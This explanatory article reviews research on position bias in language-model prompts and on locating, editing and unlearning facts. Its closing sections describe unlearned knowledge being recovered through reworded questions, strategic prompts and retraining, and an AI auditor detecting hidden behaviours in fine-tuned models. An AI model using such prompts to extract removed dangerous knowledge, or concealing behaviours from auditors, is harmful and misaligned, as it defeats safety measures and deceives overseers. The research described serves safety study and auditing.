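| Repeat the options after the context (context last) | 54.54% | 62.76% | +8.2 | 56% |

Models may answer worse when the passage comes last because the option tokens cannot attend to it. To test this, the researchers put the passage first and blocked only the attention from the option tokens to the passage. If the explanation is right, this should lower accuracy about as much as putting the passage last. Instead, accuracy fell to 12 points below the score with the passage last. This is odd because the block removes less information. The options can still attend to the question, which has already attended to the passage.

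The paper's text describes similar losses from the block in all three model families, but its model-by-model figures show average losses of about 12 points for Llama and Gemma and about 40 for Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, the block did about as much harm as the change of order, which lowers their scores by about 14 points. Most of the Qwen models fell close to guessing, even on SciQ, where they do well with the passage last. The block probably disrupted something else in the Qwen models as well, so the average loss of 26.8 points overstates how much the options' access to the passage helps.

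The researchers ran each question in both orders. In the middle and later layers of the context-last run, they replaced the vectors at the option tokens with those from the context-first run. They changed nothing else, so the 6-point gain shows that the context-first vectors carry information that helps the model answer and that the context-last run otherwise lacks.

Here too, individual models differ widely from the average. Patching raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 16.6 points, closing 92% of its gap, but made six of the 21 models worse, including both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some models may handle the transplanted vectors badly because they come from a different place in a different prompt.

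A user can repeat the options after the context, so that the prompt becomes question, options, context, options. The second copy of the options can then attend to the context. This closed more of the gap than patching did, and it raised the average accuracy of each of the 21 models by between 3.8 and 14.2 points. It did not help in every case. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost almost 5 points on SciQ.

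When a model writes out its reasoning, the new tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to both the passage and the options. Asking the 21 models to think step by step cut the accuracy gap by 49%, from 14.72 to 7.47 points. However, accuracy fell in both orders, to 58.11% with the context first and 50.64% with it last, so step-by-step reasoning did not fix the problem. Part of the decline may come from a change in scoring, since the researchers had to extract these answers from generated text.

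With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy rose from 75.50% to 90.93% when the context came last and from 87.35% to 92.90% when it came first, so the gap shrank from 11.85 points to 1.97. For a model that reasons well, step-by-step reasoning closes most of the gap but makes the output longer.

### From the explanation to a repair

Patching provides good evidence about the cause, but it is impractical to deploy. It requires access to the model's activations and a complete run of the same question with the context first, and that run already produces a more accurate answer than patching does.

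Repeating the options adds only a few tokens and works through an ordinary chat window. Unlike weakening a particular head, it also carries over from one model to another, because the causal mask is part of the design and does not depend on what a given model learned. The explanation was useful because it showed what to repeat and where to put it.

Moving the passage to the start works better than repetition when the user controls the whole prompt, since it recovers all 14.72 points. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises users to put long documents above the query, and Google's *Long context* advises them to put the question at the end. Repetition is useful when the order is fixed, such as in a conversation where someone asks a question and then pastes in the document.

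Option repetition works only for multiple-choice questions, but the same reasoning suggests repeating the entire prompt. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also reasoned from the causal mask, without examining any model's activations. In 70 comparisons without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 and significantly reduced it in none. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content rather than the extra tokens. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in only five of 28 comparisons and significantly reduced it in one.

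Repeating a long document doubles the memory that the model needs for the prompt and quadruples the computation for attention. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeat only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict from the text before them. On seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy was 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% when they repeated about 15% of the tokens. Across their experiments, the method used 59% of the memory and 79% of the prompt-processing computation that full repetition required.

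None of these methods changes the model, and Ok and Lee leave a training-time repair to future work. The obvious repair is to lift the mask while the model processes the prompt, since the whole prompt is available before the model writes anything. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (Katz, Ringel and colleagues, 2024) found that this fails if the model has not been trained for it. Two Llama models fine-tuned with the ordinary mask scored 63.3% and 79.0% on commonsense questions, but 0.0% and 5.5% when the mask was lifted for the prompt. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) attributes such failures to attention patterns that did not occur in training.

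When Katz and colleagues also lifted the mask during fine-tuning, all seven models they tested had higher average accuracy than with ordinary fine-tuning, by about 1 to 6 points, but four did worse on HellaSwag, the task with the longest prompts. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned both kinds of attention from the start, and most of them gained over a point when they could attend to the prompt in both directions. These gains are in overall accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the order gap such training would close.

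## Can bias towards certain positions in the prompt be removed?

Search results, answer options and essays being compared have to go into a prompt in some order, even when the order means nothing. A model without position bias would give the same answer whatever the order, but language models' answers often change with it. For example, models tend to find a fact more easily in the first or last document than in one in the middle, a failure known as "lost in the middle".

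Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measure the bias by asking the same questions several times, each time with the right answer at a different position. They then compare the best position with the worst:

gap = highest accuracy at any position − lowest accuracy at any position

The table gives invented accuracies for three models on questions with four options.

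| | A | B | C | D | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 82% | 75% | 71% | 76% | 76% | 11 |
| Model that always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 100 |
| Model that guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The last row shows why a gap means little without the accuracy, since random guessing has no position bias. A high average also limits the gap, so easy tests can hide a bias that would show up on harder ones. For example, if a model averages 98.5% over five positions, the gap cannot exceed 7.5 points, even if every error falls at the same position.

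### Two opposing pulls

Only two parts of a transformer, the causal mask and the position encoding, depend on a token's position. The causal mask prevents answer options from attending to a passage that comes after them. The position encoding adjusts how strongly a head attends to an earlier token based on how far back it is. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) works out mathematically how the two interact.

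The causal mask biases the model towards early tokens, and this bias grows with depth. Suppose a text has three tokens and each position spreads its attention evenly over every position it can attend to. After one layer, the vector at the third position is an equal mixture of all three tokens. In the next layer, the third position attends to three vectors that all contain some of token 1, while only its own vector contains any of token 3.

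| Layers | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. Their proof covers a simplified transformer with no neuron blocks and no residual stream to preserve each token's own vector, so it shows the direction of the bias but not how strong it is in a real model.

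Position encodings pull the other way. The simplest kind lowers a head's attention by a constant factor for every token of distance. When Wu and colleagues combined it with the causal mask, they found that the influence of a token x places back, at depth t, is roughly proportional to:

(number of routes from that token through the layers) × e^(−mx)

Here m is the strength of the decay. As distance grows, the number of routes increases and the second factor shrinks, so influence peaks at a distance of about t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, the peak is 95 tokens back at a depth of 10 layers and 190 tokens back at 20 layers. Most current models use rotary encodings, which decay more gently but involve the same trade-off.

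Position bias comes from the training data as well as the model's design. Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to look up an item in a list of eight. When the training data put the right item at random positions, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more. They did worse in the middle of the list than at both ends only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. A repair aimed at one cause may leave others in place.

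### Making the order irrelevant

One way round this is to redesign the computation so that the order cannot affect it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, did so with a method called PINE (position-invariant inference), which needs no training. The user marks which parts of the prompt are interchangeable, such as the retrieved documents. At every layer and head, PINE then does the following:

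1. It lets every document attend to every other document, in both directions. Within a document, the causal mask still applies, because word order matters there.
2. It treats whichever document is doing the reading as the last in the list, since the model learned only to read backwards.
3. It computes how strongly that document attends to each of the others with the position encoding switched off.
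4. It assigns new positions to the others, with the most strongly attended document closest.

None of these steps uses the original order, so the output cannot depend on it.

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. On the reasoning questions, Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better response came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it scored 87.6% in either order. The researchers report this as a gain of 8.7 points over the model's 78.9% on randomly ordered pairs. However, random ordering should give a score about midway between the two fixed orders, or 84%, which would put the gain nearer 3.5 points. For Llama-3-8B, the midpoint is about 73%, and the model scored 73.4% with PINE. PINE removed the dependence on order in both models, but it did not clearly improve the smaller one's accuracy.

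When Llama-3-70B answered questions using documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. PINE took about twice as long to run as the ordinary model on RewardBench and eight times as long with 20 documents, although the researchers had not optimised their code.

In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in how PINE works in practice. The proof holds for exact arithmetic, but the attention scores PINE sorts by are stored as 16-bit numbers, and are often so close that the stored values are equal. In prompts with 30 documents, such ties affected 42% of the documents, and the original order could then still decide the outcome.

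RoToR replaces the sorting with one fixed order, such as alphabetical, arranged in a circle. If the documents are A, B, C and D, the order is C, D, A, B for B and A, B, C, D for D. On 30 documents, this took 43% less time than PINE. With 20 documents, it reduced the gap of Qwen1.5-7B from 16.5 points to 0.4 and raised average accuracy from 60.3% to 62.8%. With 30 documents, it still left a gap of 5.8 points, which a fully invariant method should not have. The unmodified model scored 72.5% when the right document came first, so a user with a good search engine would do better to keep the bias and put the best result at the top.

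Some lists also contain items that depend on order, such as the option "None of the above". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, RoToR lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B across different option orders from 65.5% to 62.8%. Yoon and colleagues then ran both versions of the model on each question and took the more confident answer, after adding a margin to the original's confidence. This raised accuracy to 65.7%, 0.2 points above the original, but required a second run for each question.

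### Scaling one number in the residual stream

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried a much smaller change. They hypothesized that the causal mask leaves a record of position in the residual stream, which later heads use. To test this, they gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 pairs of random strings and asked for the partner of one string. In the early layers only, they stopped the target pair from attending to the text before it, as if the pair came first. Heads in layers 15 to 20 then attended to the pair much more, and a target pair in the middle of the list received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. Accuracy also improved. They had not changed the mask or the position encoding in those later layers, so the information must have reached them through the residual stream.

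They next looked for a single coordinate of the stream, which they call a channel, that carries this record. The search had four steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 random strings and average the activations at each position.
2. Keep the channels whose values rise or fall steadily from the start of the text to the end.
3. Take the ten smoothest of these and multiply each by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 while the model answers 100 string-matching questions.
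4. Choose the channel and multiplier with the lowest error.

In Mistral-7B the search picked channel 213. When Yu and colleagues lowered this channel at one pair, attention to that pair rose above even attention to the first pair, whether or not the question asked for it. This is good causal evidence that the channel affects attention to a position. Scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable, so the repair changes only what the last token attends to, and only in the middle layers.

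The table shows results on lists of 140 pairs for three of the eight models tested, chosen to show how much the effect varied.

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.3% | 97.5% | 37.6 | 3.8 |
| MPT-30B | 50.7% | 65.9% | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.0% | 53.9% | 47.8 | 67.8 |

Gemma and MPT both gained 15.2 points of average accuracy, but only Gemma became less biased. MPT gained 28 points at the start of the list but only 5 points three-quarters of the way through, and it got slightly worse at the end, so the accuracy gap between positions grew. LLaMA-2-13B lost accuracy at every position. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repair reduced MPT's position bias.

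The repair carried over from random strings to questions about documents, where it raised average accuracy by up to 9.3 points. Scores on MMLU changed by less than 0.2 points for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The repair added about 7% to the running time on document questions and 45% on the much longer string lists.

Better models have since replaced the open models that PINE and channel scaling were built for. Yu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5, released in 2024, was already nearly perfect on retrieval tests, so their method could improve little. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied the same general approach to reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores. All the reward models tested favoured some answer positions, with differences of 2% to 28%. Removing a direction found with a probe significantly reduced this bias in three of them.

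### Is correcting the bias enough?

Developers can also reorder the documents in the prompt instead of changing the model. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes a method that measures once how a model's attention varies with position, then uses that measurement to reorder the documents in later prompts with almost no extra computation. An older method, attention sorting, runs the model on the actual prompt, ranks the documents by the attention they receive and puts the highest-ranked last. It then repeats the cycle, typically five times.

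If attention sorting needs repeated rounds only because position distorts the attention scores, one round should be enough once the scores are corrected. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on prompts of about 28,000 tokens, with one relevant document among many others. The correction uses all but the most-attended documents to estimate how attention varies with position, then removes that pattern from the scores before sorting. An automated research system called FARS devised the study, ran the experiments and wrote most of the text. The human authors reviewed it and confirmed that the results came from real runs.

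| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.83% | 35.83% |
| One sort | 94.83% | 47.17% |
| One sort with correction | 94.83% | 55.83% |
| Five sorts | 95.50% | 70.67% |

The correction changed nothing on the first model, because a single ordinary sort already moved the relevant document to the end. On the second model, which strongly favours text near the end of the prompt, the correction closed 37% of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times. That figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final scores.

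The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. This correction was not enough, but a better estimate of the bias might close more of the gap. The result also covers only two models, both built on LLaMA-2 from 2023. Still, it is a useful warning against assuming that one known cause of a failure is the only one.

### How much bias remains

Li and colleagues tested newer models on MMLU and its translations. The table shows the gap in points for four of their eight models, none in thinking mode. For languages other than English, the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

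| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

In English, the two largest models have small gaps when they reason step by step. A test in English alone would have missed the gaps of 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Worked examples in the prompt can also add bias. Five of them raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap on direct answers in English from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

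The "lost in the middle" problem is now minor in prompts of 20 documents. The position of the right document changed GPT-5.2's score by at most 2.7 points in the four languages tested, whereas GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points when that document was in the middle. DeepSeek-V4's gap ranged from 2.7 points in English to 6.2 in Arabic.

Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had almost no position bias in Li and colleagues' tests of two DeepSeek models. For one of the models, they examined 65 document questions on which thinking mode did better than the ordinary mode. In about two-thirds of these, only thinking mode reconciled conflicting documents or picked out the relevant one. However, thinking mode requires more computation and takes longer to answer.

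The same trend appears when models write multiple-choice questions and choose where to put the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) tested an instruction to spread the right answers evenly over A to D. The instruction worked well for larger and reasoning models, but smaller models still struggled.

Four options and 20 documents are short lists, however. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 640 options. On a medical diagnosis task, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 fell from 98.5% with five options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Prompt length does not explain most of the decline, because adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text reduced accuracy far less. Part of the decline occurs because models lose confidence in the right answer as the number of wrong options grows, and part is due to position bias. At 160 options,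 81% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B fell in the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. The preference for early options remained when the list was numbered backwards, so it was not a preference for low numbers.

Attention predicted these choices poorly. Phi-4-mini attended more to options late in the list but still chose early ones, so evening out its attention would probably not have fixed the problem. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but did little to reduce the preference for early options. Splitting the list into small groups and then choosing among the winners did help, as did shuffling the list several times and combining the answers. With 160 options, each of these two methods raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 points on two tasks.

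Order effects also occur in models without a causal mask. *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh, 2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a question in both directions and scores each option without generating text. It measured how often reordering the options changed Laya's answer. This flip rate catches cases that the gap can miss, such as when the answers to two questions change in opposite directions and the changes cancel out in the average.

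| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned with options in a fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled options | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned with a parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

In the parallel layout, which Laya's developers had written but not used, all options start at the same position and cannot attend to one another. This repair follows from the mechanism, because position could affect the scores only through the part of the model that reads the text. A language model wrote and labelled the test questions, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, but the flip rates do not depend on the labels.

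The fine-tuning matters as much as the layout. Yoon and colleagues tried a similar layout on Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning, and accuracy on questions with ten documents fell from above 50% to about 12%. Removing the causal mask also failed in models that had been trained only with the mask.

### Progress without a targeted repair

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are much less biased than the models of 2023, and there is no sign that this required finding a positional channel. Li and colleagues credit size, but their comparison does not isolate it, because the larger models also differ in their training data. On direct answers in English, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-32B, at 12.1 points against 7.8. Higher accuracy also leaves less room for a gap. The evidence that reasoning reduces the bias is stronger, because it comes from comparing the same model with and without reasoning.

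Reasoning reduces position bias, which fits the causal mask explanation, since the tokens a model writes after the prompt can attend to all of it. But developers adopted reasoning because it improves answers in general, and the reduction in position bias was a side effect. A targeted fix has to compete with such general improvements. Channel scaling required a new search for each model, and by the time it was published, it was less useful for newer models.

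Targeted repairs may still be worthwhile in systems that have to answer quickly and with little computation. A reward model may score millions of answers during training, and a classifier like Laya takes a few milliseconds per question, so reasoning at length would defeat its purpose. Shuffling the options and voting can be a poor substitute. For the original Laya, voting over several orders took 4.1 times the computation and raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, because most of its mistakes were the same in every order. Fine-tuning it with shuffled options took about five minutes on one consumer graphics card and did not increase the number of passes per question.

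## Does knowing where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Developers sometimes want to correct an outdated fact in a model or remove dangerous knowledge without retraining the whole model. One approach is to find where the model stores the fact and change it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located facts with a search method called causal tracing and successfully edited them there. But later research found that edits worked about as well in layers where causal tracing had found little sign of the fact.

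### How causal tracing works

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and usually answers wrongly.
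3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one of the saved vectors, at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored vector carried information about the fact. The size of the effect is:

effect = P(right answer with one vector restored) − P(right answer in the corrupted run)

Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of where the fact passes through the model.

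Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer there.

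Most of the effect at the subject's name came from neuron blocks. Restoring only their contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When Meng and colleagues froze the neuron blocks in their corrupted state, restoring vectors in the lowest layers had little effect, so those early vectors matter because of what later neuron blocks do with them. They concluded that neuron blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

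### The rank-one edit

A neuron block contains two matrices. The first determines how strongly each neuron responds, and the second, W, contains the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. If k is the list of neuron responses, the block's output is Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table, in which the key k represents the subject and the value Wk represents the information retrieved about it.

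Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one entry in this table. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it does the following:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the neuron responses at the name's last token. This average is the key, k*.
2. Search for an output vector, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's own output. The search penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing.
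3. Change W so that the key k* produces the value v*.

The formula for the last step is:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the block gives now. The rest of the formula determines how much of this difference each key receives. C describes which neuron responses tend to occur together in ordinary text, and using its inverse keeps the disturbance to other stored facts as small as possible. For any key k, the share of the difference added to the output is:

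share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For the Space Needle's own key, the share is 1, so the output becomes v*. A subject with a share of 0 is unaffected. If another Seattle landmark has a share of 0.1, its output moves by a tenth of the difference, which may or may not change an answer.

The edit is "rank-one" because the matrix added to W is one column vector multiplied by one row vector. This structure can reveal the edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use it to identify the edited layer.

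On 10,000 statements from a question-answering dataset, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this result alone is weak evidence that ROME edits the right place. Better evidence came from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that Meng and colleagues built as a harder test. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings of those statements without changing the model's answers about similar subjects, whereas each rival method did badly at one or the other.

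### Does tracing predict the best layer?

ROME edits the same layer for every fact. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the default is layer 6, chosen from the average tracing results. But tracing places many individual facts well outside the early-to-middle layers that ROME usually edits. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this mismatch matters. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact that it places in layer 17 should be easier to change there than in layer 6.

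For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the researchers measured each layer's tracing effect, which is the share of the probability lost to noise that restoring the layer recovers. For one Space Needle prompt, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer brought it back to 46.2%, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.5. The researchers restored five neighbouring neuron blocks at a time.

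They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, such as moving the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden, and repeated this at nine different layers. The main measure of success was the rewrite score, where P is the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises P from 2% to 90% scores 0.90. Separate scores measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left facts about similar subjects unchanged, such as Marseille for an edit about Paris.

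At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

| Factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

For someone who already knows which layers are generally good for editing, tracing a particular fact adds almost nothing.

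ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The large figure for layer choice probably comes mostly from the failures at the last layer. But this can't fully explain the findings, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with the paraphrase and similar-subject scores, and with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different localisation method. They also tried three other editing methods, including fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five neighbouring ones. Editing five layers to match the five that tracing had restored made little difference.

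The researchers also tested whether tracing is a better guide to changes other than inserting a false answer. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, making the model give the answer it had given in the corrupted run, and making it give the right answer when the subject's name was noisy, as it is during tracing. Across all these tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation once the layer was known. It was most informative for the task with the noisy name, which has little practical use. It helped little with erasing facts, the task closest to removing dangerous knowledge.

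Causal tracing still gave useful general guidance by drawing attention to the neuron blocks and to the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average when it edits at that token than at others. But tracing did not provide a way to choose the layer for a given fact, and some researchers now skip it. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. Hase and colleagues caution that they studied short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relationship could differ in other settings.

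### Why both findings can be true

Causal tracing measures which vectors carry a fact when the unedited model answers a prompt. An edit succeeds wherever it is strong enough to override the original answer, which can be in many places.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron blocks in layers 16 to 20 together add 3 points to the score of "Spain" relative to "Sweden", and no other layer affects the comparison. Tracing would correctly point to layers 16 to 20. But an edit at layer 6 that adds 8 points to "Sweden" would put it ahead by 5 points without changing the layers that hold the original fact. Conversely, removing what tracing found can leave the answer unchanged if other components make up for the loss.

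Hase and colleagues propose the explanation that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle neuron block could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing finds where training happened to put a fact, but someone editing it could choose another layer in the same range.

A difficulty with this explanation is that later layers depend on what earlier ones pass to them, so it should matter where new information enters. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping a transformer's layers changes its behaviour little, but Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it does great damage. More recent work supports the view that location matters less than one might expect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning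 when they moved it to most other layers. They did not test weight edits, but their result makes it easier to see how a change in one layer could substitute for a fact stored in another.

### Editing the lookup or the output

In the invented example, the edited model answers "Sweden" while layers 16 to 20 still favour "Spain". A question in another format might bypass the edit and bring back the old answer. Checking that the edited prompt gives the new answer is therefore not enough for a developer who wants the fact gone.

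Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that some kinds of localisation are better than others for choosing where to edit. They build on earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, when a model reads an athlete's name, neuron blocks add information about that person, including their sport, to the residual stream. In the later extraction stage, other components pick out the sport and turn it into an answer at the end of the prompt.

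Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the model's output. Guo and colleagues expected such methods to favour extraction components, which affect the output directly and serve many facts. Changing these could block one way of expressing a fact but leave the fact in the residual stream. Changing the lookup stage should prevent the fact from entering it.

They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, whose answers do not fall into a few categories, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that directly affect the answer, then to find the neuron blocks that feed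 those components.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components to replace the correct sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. The training objective also included other athletes and ordinary text, to limit side effects. For comparison, they repeated the training with components chosen by causal tracing, with randomly chosen components and with the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters, so the lookup edits had no advantage from changing more of the model.

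The training prompts had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When the researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice questions, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully. Models with these edits chose the new sport at a rate more than 40 points higher than models edited in any other way. On CounterFact, lookup edits also held up best in multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts.

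Guo and colleagues next used a test that Deeb and Roger had introduced in 2024 to distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport does not reveal another's, so a model that improves on the second half must have kept some of that knowledge. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

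Probes gave similar results. In models edited with causal tracing, probes on the early layers could still identify the true sport almost perfectly, even though the models gave the wrong one. Lookup edits left the least trace of the true sport. This test is less independent than the others, because the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

Lookup edits did not always outperform other methods. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, or every player of another sport, to golf, most methods performed about equally, with lookup edits slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. The retraining test was informative only for edits to individual athletes. Edits to a whole sport were too easy to undo, because a model can generalise from half of the basketball players to the rest. The CounterFact edits were too hard to undo with any method.

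These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues also found that localisation based on outputs was often no better than training the whole model, and sometimes worse. An account of how the model recalls facts did help, because they could use it to choose which components to change to stop the old information from reaching the rest of the model. Hase and colleagues had tested paraphrases too, but the model still had to complete a sentence, which is an easier test than a multiple-choice question. Neither study shows that mapping each fact separately is worth the effort.

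A developer who controls training can choose where knowledge is stored instead of searching for it later. In 2026, Anthropic and AE Studio described GRAM, a method that adds groups of extra neurons to every layer of a transformer. Each group is set aside for one category of dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, and only that group learns from training data in its category. The developer can later remove the group. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

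### Has the model forgotten, or is it hiding the answer?

Most efforts to remove knowledge start with a model that has already learned it. In unlearning, developers train the model further to make it lose particular knowledge, and they usually judge success by test scores. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, reports that a model can appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still reveal it in response to reworded questions and strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

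Shone, who was in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Dunlap, of Anthropic, looked for the reason inside the models. In their two-part study of November 2026, they interpreted each neuron by what it adds to the residual stream as well as by what makes it respond. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases.

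The first part of the study helps explain why a fact is hard to remove cleanly. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to that fact. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), puts the number at 44 to 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After the researchers altered the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. An edit can therefore replace a correct answer with a plausible mistake. And because facts share neurons, trying to remove what a model knows about a hacking tool could also affect what it knows about the Bible.

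In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons steered models about as well as trained steering methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training of their own. According to 凤凰网, they also helped an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours. The auditor identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs, in 61% when it could also steer them along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and in 75% when it had neuron readings as well.

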